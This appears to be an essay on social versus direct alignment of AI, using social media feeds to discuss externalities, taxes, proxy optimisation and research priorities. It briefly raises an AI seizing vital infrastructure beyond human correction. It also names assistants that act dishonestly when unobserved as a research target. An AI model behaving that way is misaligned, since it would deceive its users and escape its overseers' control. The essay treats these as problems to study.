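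Critch also argues that technical research can make better laws possible. For example, if a legislature wants feeds to stop favouring hostile posts, the companies may say that no software can reliably identify them. That claim is harder to defend if researchers have published a method that works. In the comments, Daniel Filan objected that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, and that established companies sometimes shape the rules to keep out competitors. Software that identifies hostile posts could also help a government hide criticism of itself, so the value of this research depends on the rules it supports.

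### Why outsiders need some power

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, which serves a system's operator, from social alignment, which takes everyone affected into account, because of the same externalities that Critch describes. They describe one developer who ignores the polarization that a recommender causes and another who is dismayed by it, because the system's goal was narrower than what the developer wanted. The dismayed developer's problem is a failure of direct alignment, and a better-specified goal could fix it. The developer who ignores the harm would have no reason to use the improved system.

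The distinction helps with a question from the discussion of *Social media feeds misaligned when viewed through AI safety*. The post's author asked whether a feed like X's is misaligned or aligned with its owner's motives, such as profit. It can be both, because it can do what its owner wants while harming other people.

Suppose a ranking change earns a company $2 million a year and does $5 million of harm to people outside the company. A company that cares only about profit will make the change, and better engineering will help it earn the $2 million more reliably. A $5 million tax would make the change unprofitable. Korinek and Balwit prefer taxes to bans when society wants to reduce an activity but not eliminate it. They also suggest assessing the effects of AI systems, as governments do with motorways and oil pipelines, because a company may not know about the harm, or may not want to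 find out.

They also want some rules to apply directly to AI systems as well as to the companies that run them. Automation can make some old rules easier to enforce, because a lending algorithm is easier to test for bias than individual loan officers are.

Social alignment doesn't require society to agree on everything. If people agree that A is better than both B and C, but disagree about which of B and C is better, a system that chooses B when A is available is socially misaligned. When only B and C are available, there is no agreed answer, and people have to choose through politics. Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so a rule for the whole world would settle fewer cases than a rule for one town.

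Jonker (2023) argues that AI safety research has left out social alignment. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, likewise treats alignment as a question of governance, and asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Answering that takes some technical work, since harm has to be measured before it can be taxed. But the $5 million in the example also depends on how much weight to give each kind of harm, which measurement can't settle.

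### Is it all one problem?

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, regards the alignment problems of present and future AI as variants of one problem. Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT* describes his work as designing AI that pursues the intended goals of its users, its designers and society. His paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI* models a situation in which people can express their goals only through proxies. In this model, optimising the proxy helps at first but later does harm.

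In this example with invented numbers, x is how hard a feed optimises for replies. Ana enjoys some conversation but soon tires of arguments, so her benefit is 6x − x². Ben enjoys arguing more, so his is 10x − x².

| Optimisation (x) | Ana's benefit | Ben's benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | −7 | 21 |

Ana and Ben both gain as x rises from 0 to 3, and both lose once it passes 5. A method for detecting when a proxy has stopped helping would be useful to both, and perhaps to people training a much more powerful AI. Between 3 and 5, however, Ben gains and Ana loses, so no detection method can determine where in that range the company should stop.

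This supports Hadfield-Menell's view of the technical problem, and gives some support to Vendrov and Nixon's hope that lessons from feeds will carry over. But a company can restore its old ranking after a bad week, while people might not be able to regain control from an AI that had taken over vital infrastructure. Methods that rely on noticing harm and correcting it may therefore work for feeds but fail for an AI like this, where they matter most.

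### What technical work can do

Sorting objectives by whether people agree on them, as in the earlier agreement grid, and by how easy they are to specify gives four kinds of problem:

| Objective | What technical work can do | What it cannot do | Who already has reason to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreed and easy to specify**, such as code that passes a set of tests | Improve results quickly and check them automatically | Guarantee that the tests cover everything users need | Companies that sell the product |
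| **Agreed but hard to specify**, such as safe driving or an assistant that stays honest when nobody is checking | Find better rewards and expose hidden faults | Make a company delay a release until the evidence is good enough | Companies, for faults that customers or regulators notice. Governments and charities, for hidden ones |
| **Contested but easy to specify**, such as how many posts in ten should be political | Deliver whatever number somebody chooses and measure the effects | Choose the number | Whoever controls the feed, for the number they prefer |
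| **Contested and hard to specify**, such as a feed that is good for democracy | Measure side effects, find options that both sides prefer and make procedures such as bridging work better | Decide how much of one value to give up for another | Mostly governments, charities and universities |

The categories are rough, and one product can contain all four. A feed may show its most hostile posts because of a fault that nearly everyone wants fixed, while people still disagree about whether it should favor local news or holiday photos.

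### When tractable problems are crowded

When people agree on an objective, the problem is more tractable because researchers can tell when they have made progress. It also becomes less neglected, because a solution is easier to sell and companies hire people to work on it. Few people work on problems with contested objectives, partly because nobody can be sure what a solution would look like or who would buy it.

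Suppose two problems each cause the loss of a million years of healthy life a year. The first is a common fault in AI assistants. A hundred extra researchers could solve 20 per cent of it, but companies would otherwise have done the same work six months later. The second is the harm that social media feeds do to people who don't use them. The same researchers could solve only 2 per cent of it, but nobody else would have made that progress for 20 years.

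The work on assistants saves 0.2 × 1 million × 0.5 = 100,000 life-years. The work on feeds saves 0.02 × 1 million × 20 = 400,000 life-years, four times as many, although the problem is a tenth as tractable.

Shah's objection can reverse the result. If the work on feeds has a 60 per cent chance of helping and a 40 per cent chance of doing equal harm, its average benefit falls to a fifth, or 80,000 life-years. A neglected problem is therefore worth choosing only if researchers can be reasonably confident that their work will help, and when the objective is contested, they must also ask whom it will help.

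Hidden faults in AI assistants are a good target for alignment research. Nearly everyone wants an assistant that stays honest when nobody is checking, so there is little doubt that success would be good. Researchers can already test for some kinds of dishonesty, so the problem is at least partly tractable. Because customers rarely see these faults, companies have less reason to fix them than to fix flattery or broken code.

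Research on feeds can also do well if it concentrates on the parts people agree about. Measuring how a ranking affects people is useful to both its supporters and its opponents, and governments need such measurements before they can tax or forbid anything. Companies have little reason to publish results that might be used against them, so independent researchers could add a lot if companies share the data voluntarily or are legally required to.
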